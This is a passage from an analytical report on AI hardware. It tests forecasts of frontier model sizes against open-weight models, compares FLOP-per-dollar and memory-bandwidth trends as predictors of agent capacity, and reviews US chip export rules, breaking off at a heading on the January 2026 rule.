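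The 24-fold jump from 2026 to 2028 combines a 6-fold rise in active parameters with a nearly 4-fold rise in sparsity. Nesov assumes higher sparsity because he expects the Kyber rack to make much sparser models practical. If sparsity stayed at 8, his method would give about 75 trillion parameters in 2028.

The Kyber rack is now unlikely to arrive in time to raise the limit for 2028. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* cites SemiAnalysis as saying that problems in making the circuit boards have delayed the rack to 2028, and that Nvidia has dropped the more powerful version of Rubin Ultra. Nvidia replied only "Our roadmap is intact", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* (2026). If the report is right, Kyber racks will not be common until 2029 by Nesov's one-year rule. The limit for 2028 would stay at Rubin's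 83 trillion parameters, which is a third of his forecast but still just enough for a 75-trillion-parameter model.

### Testing the forecasts against open models

Developers who publish a model's weights also reveal its size. In 2024, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 had 405 billion parameters, all of them active. That December, DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion, according to kenhuangus's *Agentic AI*. Moonshot AI reached a trillion in July 2025, according to its *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* dates to 24 April 2026, has 1.6 trillion.

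The largest open-weight model is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Alibaba followed within weeks with a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, described in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. In October, Mistral announced a smaller model, Large 4. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) says the company trained it on 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs over about two months.

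| Model | Date | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 405 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1,000 | 49 | 20 |

The parameter count of the largest open model grew 7-fold in the two years to July 2026. At that rate, the largest open model would have about 19 trillion parameters in mid-2028 and 350 trillion in mid-2031, roughly a twelfth and a quarter of Nesov's forecasts, respectively. The gap is wide, though some gap is to be expected because open models trail closed ones in compute.

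Models released up to 2025 fit Nesov's serving limits fairly well. He argues that Chinese developers designed their models for eight-GPU servers, which can serve only about a trillion parameters at a good speed. He thinks they had too little compute to train many active parameters, so they filled the rest of the available memory with experts. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both at or below that limit.

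Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes in 4-bit form, more than the 1.1 terabytes of HBM in an H200 server. Moonshot AI recommends running the model on systems of 64 or more linked accelerators. A GB200 rack could hold nearly ten copies of the weights.

Mistral is a more informative case because it had the newer hardware. Racks of Grace Blackwell GPUs can serve models of 20 trillion parameters or more, yet Mistral built a model with one trillion. In two months at 40% of peak speed, 4,000 of these GPUs perform 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the number format. Nesov's formula gives 120 to 240 billion active parameters for that much compute, but the model has 49 billion. Mistral may have spent some of those two months on later stages of training, which would narrow the difference.

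Better data are available for two other models, which show the same pattern. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 480 per active parameter. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion, or at least 650 per active parameter. Both ratios are at least double the 240 that Nesov considers best at such high sparsity. With the same compute, his formula would have given K2 about 45 billion active parameters instead of 32 billion, and V4-Pro 81 billion instead of 49 billion.

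Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains why developers depart from the formula. Scaling laws give the model size that needs the least training compute to reach a given level of ability. But once a company spends heavily on serving a model, it saves money by training a smaller model on more text. Meta, for example, used far more training compute for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than for the Llama 2 model of the same size. Nesov's method leaves out this trade-off, so it tends to overestimate model size.

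### Estimates for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, has about 1.8 trillion parameters and its successor GPT-4o only about 200 billion. The serving limit can't explain a drop that large. Nesov thinks hardware constrained models most around that time, but his limit for 2024 was 1.1 to 1.3 trillion parameters, five or six times GPT-4o's estimated size. Epoch's explanation, that OpenAI was trying to serve a surge of users cheaply, fits better.

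GPT-4 itself exceeded the 1.3 trillion that Nesov allows for 2023. He replies that speed mattered less before models wrote long chains of reasoning.

One way to estimate the size of a closed model is to test how many obscure facts it can recall. Each weight can store only a limited amount of information, so a model that recalls more facts probably has more parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* critiques a paper that used this method to estimate that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, Claude Opus 4.6 has 5.3 trillion and GPT-4o has 720 billion.

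The estimate for GPT-5.5 is close to Nesov's 10 trillion for 2026, but the method is too rough for the match to be strong evidence. Its estimate for GPT-4o is 3.6 times Epoch's. Correcting the questions and the accuracy calculation cut its estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 by nearly the same factor, from 4.0 trillion to 1.1 trillion, with a range of 0.2 to 6.5 trillion. If the estimate for GPT-5.5 were also 3.6 times too high, the model would have about 2.7 trillion parameters, almost the same as Kimi K3.

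Nesov's formula can also be used to estimate a model's maximum size from its observed speed. He guesses that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, had about 7 trillion parameters. GB200 racks were not yet widely available, so a model that large would have needed a pipeline of five eight-GPU B200 servers. Each pass would take 68 milliseconds, and even with speculative decoding a user would get at most 44 tokens a second. He notes that if GPT-4.5 was faster than that before the racks arrived, it was probably smaller.

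### Objections and replies

#### Sparsity

A commenter on Nesov's argument expected leading closed models to be sparser than he assumes. With a sparsity of 30, the 2026 model would have about 30 trillion parameters instead of 10 trillion, which is more than that year's racks could serve at Nesov's target speed.

Nesov replied that the best sparsity depends on which resource is scarce. If the number of active parameters is fixed, adding experts makes the model better. He estimates that a sparsity of 8 helps about as much as tripling the training compute, and a sparsity of 30 about as much as multiplying it by six. If the serving hardware limits total parameters, it is better to have more of them active, as long as the developer can pay for the training. Sparser models also need more text per active parameter, which makes them less attractive when data is scarce.

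The commenter became more open to low sparsity in the largest models, but pointed out that nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have. Images, video and code from users could take the total well past 200 trillion tokens.

#### The form of the scaling law

The same commenter objected to Nesov's assumption of a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, which DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law also makes. A newer law called Farseer predicts that the best ratio rises with training compute, which would make large models smaller than Nesov forecasts. The commenter tested the Chinchilla formula's errors on the results of Farseer's experiments and found a pattern that would have a probability of about 2 in a billion if the errors were random.

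Nesov replied that the Farseer experiments used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so applying the law to his forecasts means extrapolating it by nearly eight orders of magnitude. He takes his ratios from the largest experiments he can find and expects those ratios to stay roughly constant.

The dispute over the best ratio has a limited effect on his estimates of model size. If the ratio were twice as high, his method would make the 2026 model about a quarter smaller and the 2028 model about a sixth smaller. The effect shrinks in later years because data is already short. A higher ratio then adds to the shortfall, and his method makes up half of the increase with a larger model.

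#### Spreading experts over many racks

In Nesov's pipeline, the racks read their weights one after another. An operator could instead spread each layer's experts across many racks, which would all read at once. The bandwidth of a single scale-up system would then no longer limit the model's size.

DeepSeek-V3 already runs this way. Its smallest decode unit uses about 320 H800 GPUs, with 25.6 terabytes of memory in total, to serve a 671-billion-parameter model.

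Nesov accepts that this is possible but doubts that it works for the largest models, because every layer must send data over the slower network between racks and back. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, according to Moonshot AI, so each pass would cross that network 186 times. At 10 microseconds per crossing, the delay would add 1.9 milliseconds, or 5% of the 37.5 milliseconds available. At 100 microseconds, it would take about half of the available time. Whether this works therefore depends on the delay per crossing under heavy traffic, and Nesov gives no measurement of it.

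The most serious objection to the serving limits is DeepSeek's example, which suggests that developers can exceed them by designing the model and the network together, though perhaps at a higher cost per token.

#### Price

Another commenter was surprised by the jump from 10 to 240 trillion parameters. Nesov replied that serving cost depends mostly on active parameters and cache, so extra experts add little cost as long as the model fits. The 2028 model would have six times as many active parameters as the 2026 one, but he estimates that arithmetic will be 1.8 times cheaper on Rubin than on the GB200, so the cost per token would rise about 3.3-fold. From a 2026 price of $10 per million input tokens, he gets 2028 prices of $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens.

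He concludes that companies have little reason to keep their largest models much smaller than the hardware allows. Mistral's choice of a trillion parameters suggests that, at least for a smaller company, cost or training compute still matters more.

### If the training-compute guesses are too high

Nesov's forecasts depend on frontier pretraining runs reaching 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. His guess for 2025, 6 × 10^26, is close to Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. But Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

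Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" leaves room for larger runs. He thinks some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, used less than 10^26, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more.

By his formula, 10^26 FLOP supports about 370 billion active parameters, or 3 trillion in total at a sparsity of 8, which is close to the size of Kimi K3. If his compute guesses were 13 times too high in every year, the forecast for 2028 would fall from 240 trillion parameters to about 35 trillion, and the one for 2031 from 1,400 trillion to about 210 trillion. Model sizes would still grow quickly, but Rubin racks could easily serve the 2028 model, so there would be no need to wait for Kyber.

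### How much memory training needs

Training takes far more memory per parameter than serving. Training with Adam, a common optimizer (the method that adjusts the weights), means storing each weight, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients, at up to 32 bits each. Together they take up to 16 bytes per parameter, 32 times as much as a 4-bit weight takes in serving. *Kimi K2* describes Moonshot's use of an optimizer from the Muon family, which stores one running average instead of two and so saves 4 bytes per parameter.

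The chips must also store activations for the text they are processing. If they save one activation per layer and recompute the rest, a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation needs about 1.3 megabytes per token. A developer can reduce the total memory needed by processing each batch in slices.

The training state of Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet, would take about 1.15 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. A participant's eight B200 GPUs together have 1.5 terabytes of HBM, which leaves a few hundred gigabytes for activations and other data.

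Large clusters have far more memory than they need to hold one copy of a model's training state. For Mistral Large 4, a copy would take about 16 terabytes, slightly more than a GB200 rack holds. Mistral's 4,000 GPUs have at least 770 terabytes of memory, so the copy would occupy about 2% of it. A 240-trillion-parameter model would need 3.8 petabytes, or about 280 GB200 racks. That is under 2% of the memory in the three gigawatts of hardware that Nesov assumes for 2028.

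Such a model is hard to train because its state is spread across many racks. If it had 100 layers, each layer's state would take about 38 terabytes, nearly three GB200 racks, so tokens would have to cross the slower network to reach their experts in every layer. This is less of a problem in pretraining than in decode because no user is waiting for the next token. Nesov expects developers to be able to pretrain models that are too large to serve efficiently.

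Reinforcement learning has the same memory limits as decode, so a model too large to serve at a useful speed is also slow to train this way.

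## Do memory and interconnect predict AI progress better than FLOP per dollar?

FLOP/s per dollar better predicts how much training a budget buys. Memory bandwidth and capacity better predict how many AI agents can run at once, provided the agents keep their long histories in memory instead of reprocessing them at every step. No chip specification has been a good predictor of the price of generated text, because rack design and software have had much larger effects on it.

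If the trends of 2023 to 2025 continue to 2030, a forecast based on FLOP per dollar gives 2.7 times as many agents for the same money as one based on bandwidth per dollar. That gap changes some conclusions about AI timelines but barely affects others.

### Three things to predict

Training compute is the number of FLOP a developer can use to build a model. Chips run at 30–50% of their peak speed during pretraining, so peak FLOP/s per dollar tracks training compute fairly well.

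Cost per token is what an operator pays to generate each token of text. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, a guest essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, chips generating text reach only about 10% of their peak speed, so extra arithmetic speed would change this cost little.

The third target is the number of agents that can run at once. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often calling other software. While it waits for that software, its KV cache must stay in memory or be recomputed later, so memory capacity matters as well as bandwidth.

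### What a dollar buys on each chip

Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Another chip's price can be calculated by dividing its total processing performance (TPP) by its performance per dollar in Epoch's series. The next table uses late-2025 dollars and measures arithmetic speed in billions of 8-bit operations a second (GFLOP/s). The A100's specifications come from *Memory-Bound Inference*, and the H20's arithmetic speed comes from Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs*.

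| Chip (year of price) | Price | Arithmetic (GFLOP/s per $) | HBM bandwidth (MB/s per $) | HBM capacity (MB per $) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2023) | $13,000 | 48 | 154 | 6.2 |
| H100 (2023) | $32,000 | 62 | 105 | 2.5 |
| H100 (2025) | $26,000 | 76 | 129 | 3.1 |
| H20 (2025) | $12,000 | 25 | 333 | 8.0 |
| GB200 (2025) | $37,000 | 135 | 216 | 5.2 |
| GB300 (2025) | $42,000 | 179 | 190 | 6.9 |
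| Rubin (2026), price at which it matches the GB300 | not in Epoch's series | $98,000 | $101,000 | $42,000 |

The memory trend depends heavily on the starting chip. From the A100 to the GB300, arithmetic per dollar grew 3.7-fold, while memory bandwidth per dollar grew 1.2-fold and capacity per dollar 1.1-fold. Starting from the 2023 H100 instead, arithmetic grew 2.9-fold, bandwidth 1.8-fold and capacity 2.7-fold. The H100 is a low starting point for memory capacity per dollar because it cost two and a half times as much as the A100 and held no more.

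Weighting the chips by sales avoids having to choose one. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $0.76 billion on A100s and $1.83 billion on H100s. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent $0.61 billion on H100s and H200s, $15.5 billion on GB200s and $32 billion on GB300s. The average dollar therefore bought:

- 58 GFLOP/s in early 2023 and 164 in late 2025, a rise of 46% a year
- 119 MB/s of bandwidth and then 198, a rise of 20% a year
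- 3.6 MB of capacity and then 6.3, a rise of 23% a year

The 46% covers only Nvidia's main chips and comes from comparing two quarters, but it is close to the 49% that Epoch fitted to the whole market.

Rubin doesn't follow this pattern. It has 2.3 times the GB300's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth, so FLOP per dollar and bandwidth per dollar change by almost the same factor whatever Rubin costs. Its memory capacity is the same, so if it costs more than $42,000, a dollar buys less memory than it did with a GB300.

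All three columns divide by the price of the whole chip, so all three fall when HBM gets more expensive. FLOP/s per dollar therefore already reflects the price of memory, but not how much memory a buyer gets.

### The H20 and the H200

The cleanest test would change a chip's arithmetic and leave its memory alone, or the reverse. Two Nvidia products come close.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but 19% more memory bandwidth and 20% more memory capacity. Somala reports that the H20 generates 20% more tokens a second than the H100 at its peak, with 25% less delay between tokens when serving few users. SemiAnalysis had already described one of Nvidia's new chips for China as over 20% faster before mass production began, so Somala's 20% figure may come from specifications rather than tests.

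A comparison on besthub.dev, a minor source, measured the speed of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on single GPUs, in batches of 16, at three combinations of input and output length. On average, the H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100 and 1.8 times as fast as the A100. Ratios of memory bandwidth would have predicted 1.2 and 2.0, much closer than the 0.15 and 0.47 predicted by ratios of 16-bit arithmetic speed.

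The H20 generates tokens 1.1 times as fast as the H100, which at Epoch's prices works out to 2.4 times as many tokens per dollar. A prediction based on FLOP/s per dollar would have been a third as many tokens per dollar as the H100, too low by a factor of more than seven. Part of the H20's advantage comes from its low price in a market cut off from better chips.

The H20 loses its advantage when prompts are long and replies are short. When the earlier dense model with 70 billion parameters in 8-bit form serves one user, a prompt of 4,096 tokens needs at least 0.3 seconds of arithmetic on an H100 and 1.9 seconds on an H20. The H20 then saves 3.4 milliseconds on each token it writes, so it catches up after about 480 tokens.

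The H200 has 1.4 times the memory bandwidth of the H100 and 1.8 times the capacity, with the same arithmetic performance. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the two chips use the same logic die, but the H200 has six stacks of a newer type of HBM instead of five. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the investment firm Wing VC, reports a speedup of up to 1.9-fold on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The extra bandwidth alone can't account for that much, so the extra room for users' caches probably helped too.

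Epoch's price-performance series lists the H200 with the same specifications and price as the H100, so FLOP/s per dollar in the series does not change when buyers choose the H200 for its memory.

### From chips to racks

Memory specifications predict well when two chips are otherwise alike. Across generations, reported gains exceed every ratio on the specification sheet.

| Change | Arithmetic per GPU | Bandwidth per GPU | Capacity per GPU | Reported gain in serving |
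|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1–1.2 |
| H100 to H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | Up to 1.9 |
| H100 to GB300 rack | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | About 20 on an agent benchmark |
| GB300 rack to Rubin rack | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | Up to 35 in cost per token |

The 20-fold figure comes from *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026), a news report on a test called AA-AgentPerf. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and measures how many agents a system can run at once, per megawatt, without falling below set speeds.

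The 35-fold figure comes from Nvidia's own measurements, published on the company's blog in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). Vendors choose the comparison that favours them most, so typical gains are probably smaller.

Much of the jump from the H100 to Blackwell comes from interconnect, because a Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs and an H100 server links only 8. The larger group matters most for mixture-of-experts models. If an operator spreads the experts over the whole rack, each GPU holds a ninth as many. At the same load per GPU, each expert also receives tokens from nine times as many users, so each read of its weights serves more tokens.

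According to a summary on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, the resulting gain is 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, depending on how fast each user wants the text. The figures come from a benchmark published in *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici, Shan et al., 2026). At the highest speeds the gain shrinks because batches become so small that the work fits on 8 GPUs.

Interconnect has a large effect on cost per token, but it improves in steps. NVLink speed per dollar rose only about 1.5-fold from the 2023 H100 to the GB300. A trend line fitted to speed per dollar would have missed the jump in the number of GPUs that NVLink connects.

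### Epoch's totals for bandwidth and agents

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold to date can together read about 70 million terabytes a second from HBM, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. Epoch multiplies each quarter's shipments from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei by the memory bandwidth of each chip, then adds up the quarters.

The hardest step is separating the H100 from the H200, because Nvidia reports their sales together. Epoch models the H200's share as an S-shaped curve and favours the curves that best match six known facts, such as a share of about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 and about 85% by early 2025. Other assumptions about which variants sold best give a total of 68 to 75 million and 4.0- to 4.5-fold growth. The total counts chips shipped, including any not yet installed.

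Arithmetic capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, more slowly than bandwidth, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The two growth rates probably differ because they cover different periods, and running totals grow fastest soon after counting starts. Chip data suggest that bandwidth is not outpacing arithmetic. A GB300 has about 40% less bandwidth per operation than an H100. The 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 supply about 27 million terabytes a second, or 39% of total bandwidth, and about 40% of total arithmetic capacity by Epoch's estimate. The rest of the stock must therefore have nearly the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic as Blackwell.

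A newer estimate directly measures the capacity to serve agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li multiplied chip sales by each chip's score on the Inference Performance Index, which combines arithmetic speed with memory and the links between chips. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

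By these figures, the average unit of arithmetic could support 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. That is a large increase for one year, but it does not independently confirm that memory is the better predictor. Nobody has counted the agents, and the 4.6 is calculated from an index that already assumes memory and interconnect matter.

Epoch has also forecast agent numbers from memory alone. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many GB300-equivalent GPUs projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 could supply, because HBM is the scarce part. They multiplied this by the number of agents each GPU can run and found that the hardware could run enough of today's best models to match the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If each agent works all 168 hours of the week, that is about 33 to 167 million agents. The same hardware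 could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a cheaper model.

### When agents reuse their history

Epoch's study of a possible compute crunch supports FLOP as the predictor. It modelled Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on Nvidia's Blackwell racks. Each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and each phase took as long as the slower of arithmetic and memory reads. Operators can overlap the two phases, so that idle arithmetic units read one user's prompt while the memory is busy with another user's reply. For a GB200 rack serving N users, a full cycle then takes the longer of

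arithmetic: 1.5 × N milliseconds

memory: 869 + 0.5 × N milliseconds

Above about 870 users, arithmetic speed is the limit. Epoch checked the model against 111 real test runs and found that racks reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. Its final estimate of about 400,000 tokens a second per rack is close to what arithmetic alone allows at 65% efficiency. Epoch therefore expects the world's capacity to serve text to grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with arithmetic capacity.

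The result depends on an assumption that suits chat better than agents. Epoch treated every request as a single exchange in which the rack processes the whole prompt from scratch. An agent resends its accumulated history at each step, with a little added. If the rack has kept the KV cache from the previous step, it needs to process only the new part.

Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, describes a SemiAnalysis test based on 393 real coding sessions, in which the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Epoch's formulas give the following for one such request on a GB200 rack at peak speeds:

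- Reading the whole prompt takes about 125 milliseconds of arithmetic.
- The KV cache is about 5 gigabytes. Reading it 444 times takes about 4 milliseconds.
- Writing the 444 tokens takes about 1.4 milliseconds of arithmetic.

If none of the prompt is reused, arithmetic takes about 30 times as long as memory access. If the rack already holds 98% of the prompt, the two take equal time, and with more reuse memory is the limit. At the efficiencies Epoch measured, they take equal time at about 94%. FLOP/s would then predict agent capacity well for an operator who reuses 80% of each prompt, while memory bandwidth would be a good predictor at 99%.

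After storing the model's weights, a GB200 rack has room for the caches of about 2,600 sessions of this length, and a GB300 rack for about 4,000. SemiAnalysis reports that long agent conversations strain HBM so much that operators move caches to ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives. The cost of running agents therefore also depends on ordinary DRAM prices, which neither FLOP/s nor HBM bandwidth reflects.

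### The case against memory as a predictor

#### Software moves the limit

Smaller KV caches and shorter number formats both cut the bytes a chip must read for each token. According to Somala, DeepSeek's compressed cache shifts short and medium-length conversations from memory-limited toward compute-limited. Epoch estimates that speculative decoding triples decode speed at a fixed batch size but raises total throughput only 1.6- to 2-fold, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

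Some software changes improve performance or cost as much as a new hardware generation does. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a personal summary of the InferenceX results, reports that one form of speculative decoding cut the cost on GB300 hardware from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, at 150 tokens a second per user. That 21-fold saving applies near the top of the hardware's speed range, where a small gain in speed allows much larger batches. In *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the company doubleAI says its software tripled peak throughput on B200 chips compared with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and beat published results for comparable GB300 systems. The claim is the company's own and covers one model.

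Splitting prefill and decode between different chips weakens any single predictor further, because each group of chips then has its own bottleneck. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents' needs for arithmetic, bandwidth and capacity vary so much with the task and model design that data centres should mix several kinds of hardware. Forecasters would then need to know how much of each kind is in use.

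#### Some chips have no HBM

Chips from Groq and Cerebras keep data in memory built into the processor. Groq's latest chip has no HBM, yet it reads its own memory at 150 terabytes a second, about 19 times as fast as a GB300 reads its HBM. Epoch's bandwidth total leaves out both companies, though both are now commercially significant. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras serves OpenAI's models and that Nvidia absorbed Groq's team in a $20 billion deal.

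One response is to replace the single trend line with a separate model for each type of chip. The GPU model would track how much of the chips' peak speed operators achieve, the Groq model would track the cost of on-chip memory, and the Cerebras model would track how many wafer-sized chips TSMC can make. This would describe the hardware better, but most of the curves would be based on only a handful of products. A GPU trend still covers most of the market for the next few years, since Epoch AI attributes more than 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia alone, but this is a weaker reason to use it for longer forecasts.

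#### Price and cost are different targets

Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in the SemiAnalysis agent test, though Faisal calls the results a preview. Nvidia's rack returned the first token sooner, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). Buyers would rank the two chips differently depending on whether they want cheap tokens or fast ones.

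Demand also affects what users pay. Epoch estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. If that continues, the price of text from large models could rise even while the hardware cost of producing it falls.

#### Algorithms improve faster than hardware

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Arithmetic per dollar improves about 1.5-fold and bandwidth per dollar 1.2-fold, so the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in the algorithmic rate. Epoch AI found that the price users pay for a fixed level of performance falls even faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level. That range is too wide for either hardware trend to explain much of it.

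### One forecast to 2030, worked twice

Suppose that the chips a company buys in 2025 can run 1 million agents. Its spending on chips grows 50% a year, close to the 56% rise in the spending Epoch tracked between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. Software stays the same. If g is the yearly growth in hardware per dollar, then

agents from 2030 purchases = 1 million × (1.5 × (1 + g))^5

The company gets 50 million agents if g is based on arithmetic per dollar (0.46), but only 19 million if it is based on bandwidth per dollar (0.20). At the slower rate, it reaches 50 million about 20 months later.

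The same two rates can replace the hardware rate in the earlier example, where effective compute grew from that of a $1 billion training run in 2025 to 10^32 FLOP in just under 14 years.

| Result | FLOP/s per dollar (46% a year) | HBM bandwidth per dollar (20% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar at the end of 2030 (end of 2025 = 1) | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Agents from 2030 purchases | 50 million | 19 million |
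| Purchases support 50 million agents | End of 2030 | August 2032 |
| Years until training reaches 10^32 effective FLOP | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| The same, if algorithms improve sixfold a year | 4.9 | 5.4 |

For training, the three-year difference is an upper bound, because it would apply only if memory bandwidth limited the whole run. A growing share of reinforcement learning would move the estimate part of the way toward the slower figure. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, even the full difference shrinks to about five months. Forecasts of when AI reaches a given ability therefore hardly depend on which hardware curve they use.

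Memory bandwidth matters more for forecasts in which AI rapidly speeds up its own research, because these need many copies of a capable model working at once. A company with 19 million agents instead of 50 million would still have a huge workforce, but in a model where progress depends on the number of AI researchers, the speed-up would come later and start smaller. Memory bandwidth, which Dean uses to count AI researchers in the AI 2027 compute forecast, therefore suits these forecasts better than H100-equivalents do.

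The factor of 2.7 could also disappear. It depends on arithmetic continuing to grow faster than bandwidth, as it did from 2023 to 2025. From the GB300 to Rubin, both grew by about the same factor, and if later chips keep that balance, the two forecasts will agree. Memory capacity would then be the quantity to track, because Rubin added none and every agent that keeps its history needs memory to store it.

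## How do chip export rules count memory and interconnect?

The United States has limited sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has to decide which specifications make a chip powerful. BIS first counted arithmetic performance and the links between chips, then arithmetic performance alone, and has since added memory.

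| Date | What BIS measured | Limit | Chip designed to stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic and chip-to-chip bandwidth | 4,800 (on the scale now called TPP) and 600 GB/s | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | TPP, and TPP per unit of chip area | 4,800, or less for a dense chip | H20 |
| December 2024 | HBM stacks, by bandwidth per unit of area | 2 GB/s per mm² | None |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s for memory | RTX 6000D |
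| January 2026 | TPP and total DRAM bandwidth | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | None (the H200 and MI325X already existed) |

### From interconnect to arithmetic

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and bandwidth to and from other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a TPP of 4,992 and 600 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth. The bandwidth limit did not count data going to and from memory.

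Nvidia therefore made versions of its best chips with the same arithmetic speed and memory but slower links. The A800 and H800 had 400 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. Adding the H800's ordinary connection to the rest of the server brings its total to 528, still under the limit. Slower links make it harder to split a model's layers across chips, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

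In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test from the 2022 rule, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could sell small, efficient chips below the TPP limit and let buyers combine them. Chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 needed a licence if their density was 1.6 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed one if it was 3.2 or more.

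The change also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300. The 2022 rule had not covered the card because it had no fast link to other chips. Nvidia then made a slower version for China.

The H20 falls just under the new limits, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a density of about 2.9 against a limit of 3.2. Because the rule did not count memory or interconnect, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full NVLink speed and more memory bandwidth than the H100. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but generates text about as fast.

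### Limits on memory

In December 2024 BIS began to control the memory itself. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* requires a licence for HBM stacks with bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, the rule added eight entries to the list of controlled goods and extended US jurisdiction to more products made abroad.

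The limit is low enough to cover all HBM in production. An HBM3 stack is about 11 millimetres on each side, so its bandwidth of 819 gigabytes a second works out to roughly 6.8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of that size would have to run below about 240 gigabytes a second to fall outside the rule. That is slower than the HBM2 of 2016, so no maker had a reason to design a product for that limit.

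The HBM control didn't affect the H20 because it covered loose stacks, not memory already attached to a processor. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and supply commitments.

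Reuters later put the new limit on memory bandwidth at 1,400 gigabytes a second and reported that Nvidia had designed the RTX 6000D to reach 1,398. That chip uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. The government began licensing the H20 again in the summer of 2025.

### The January 2026 rule

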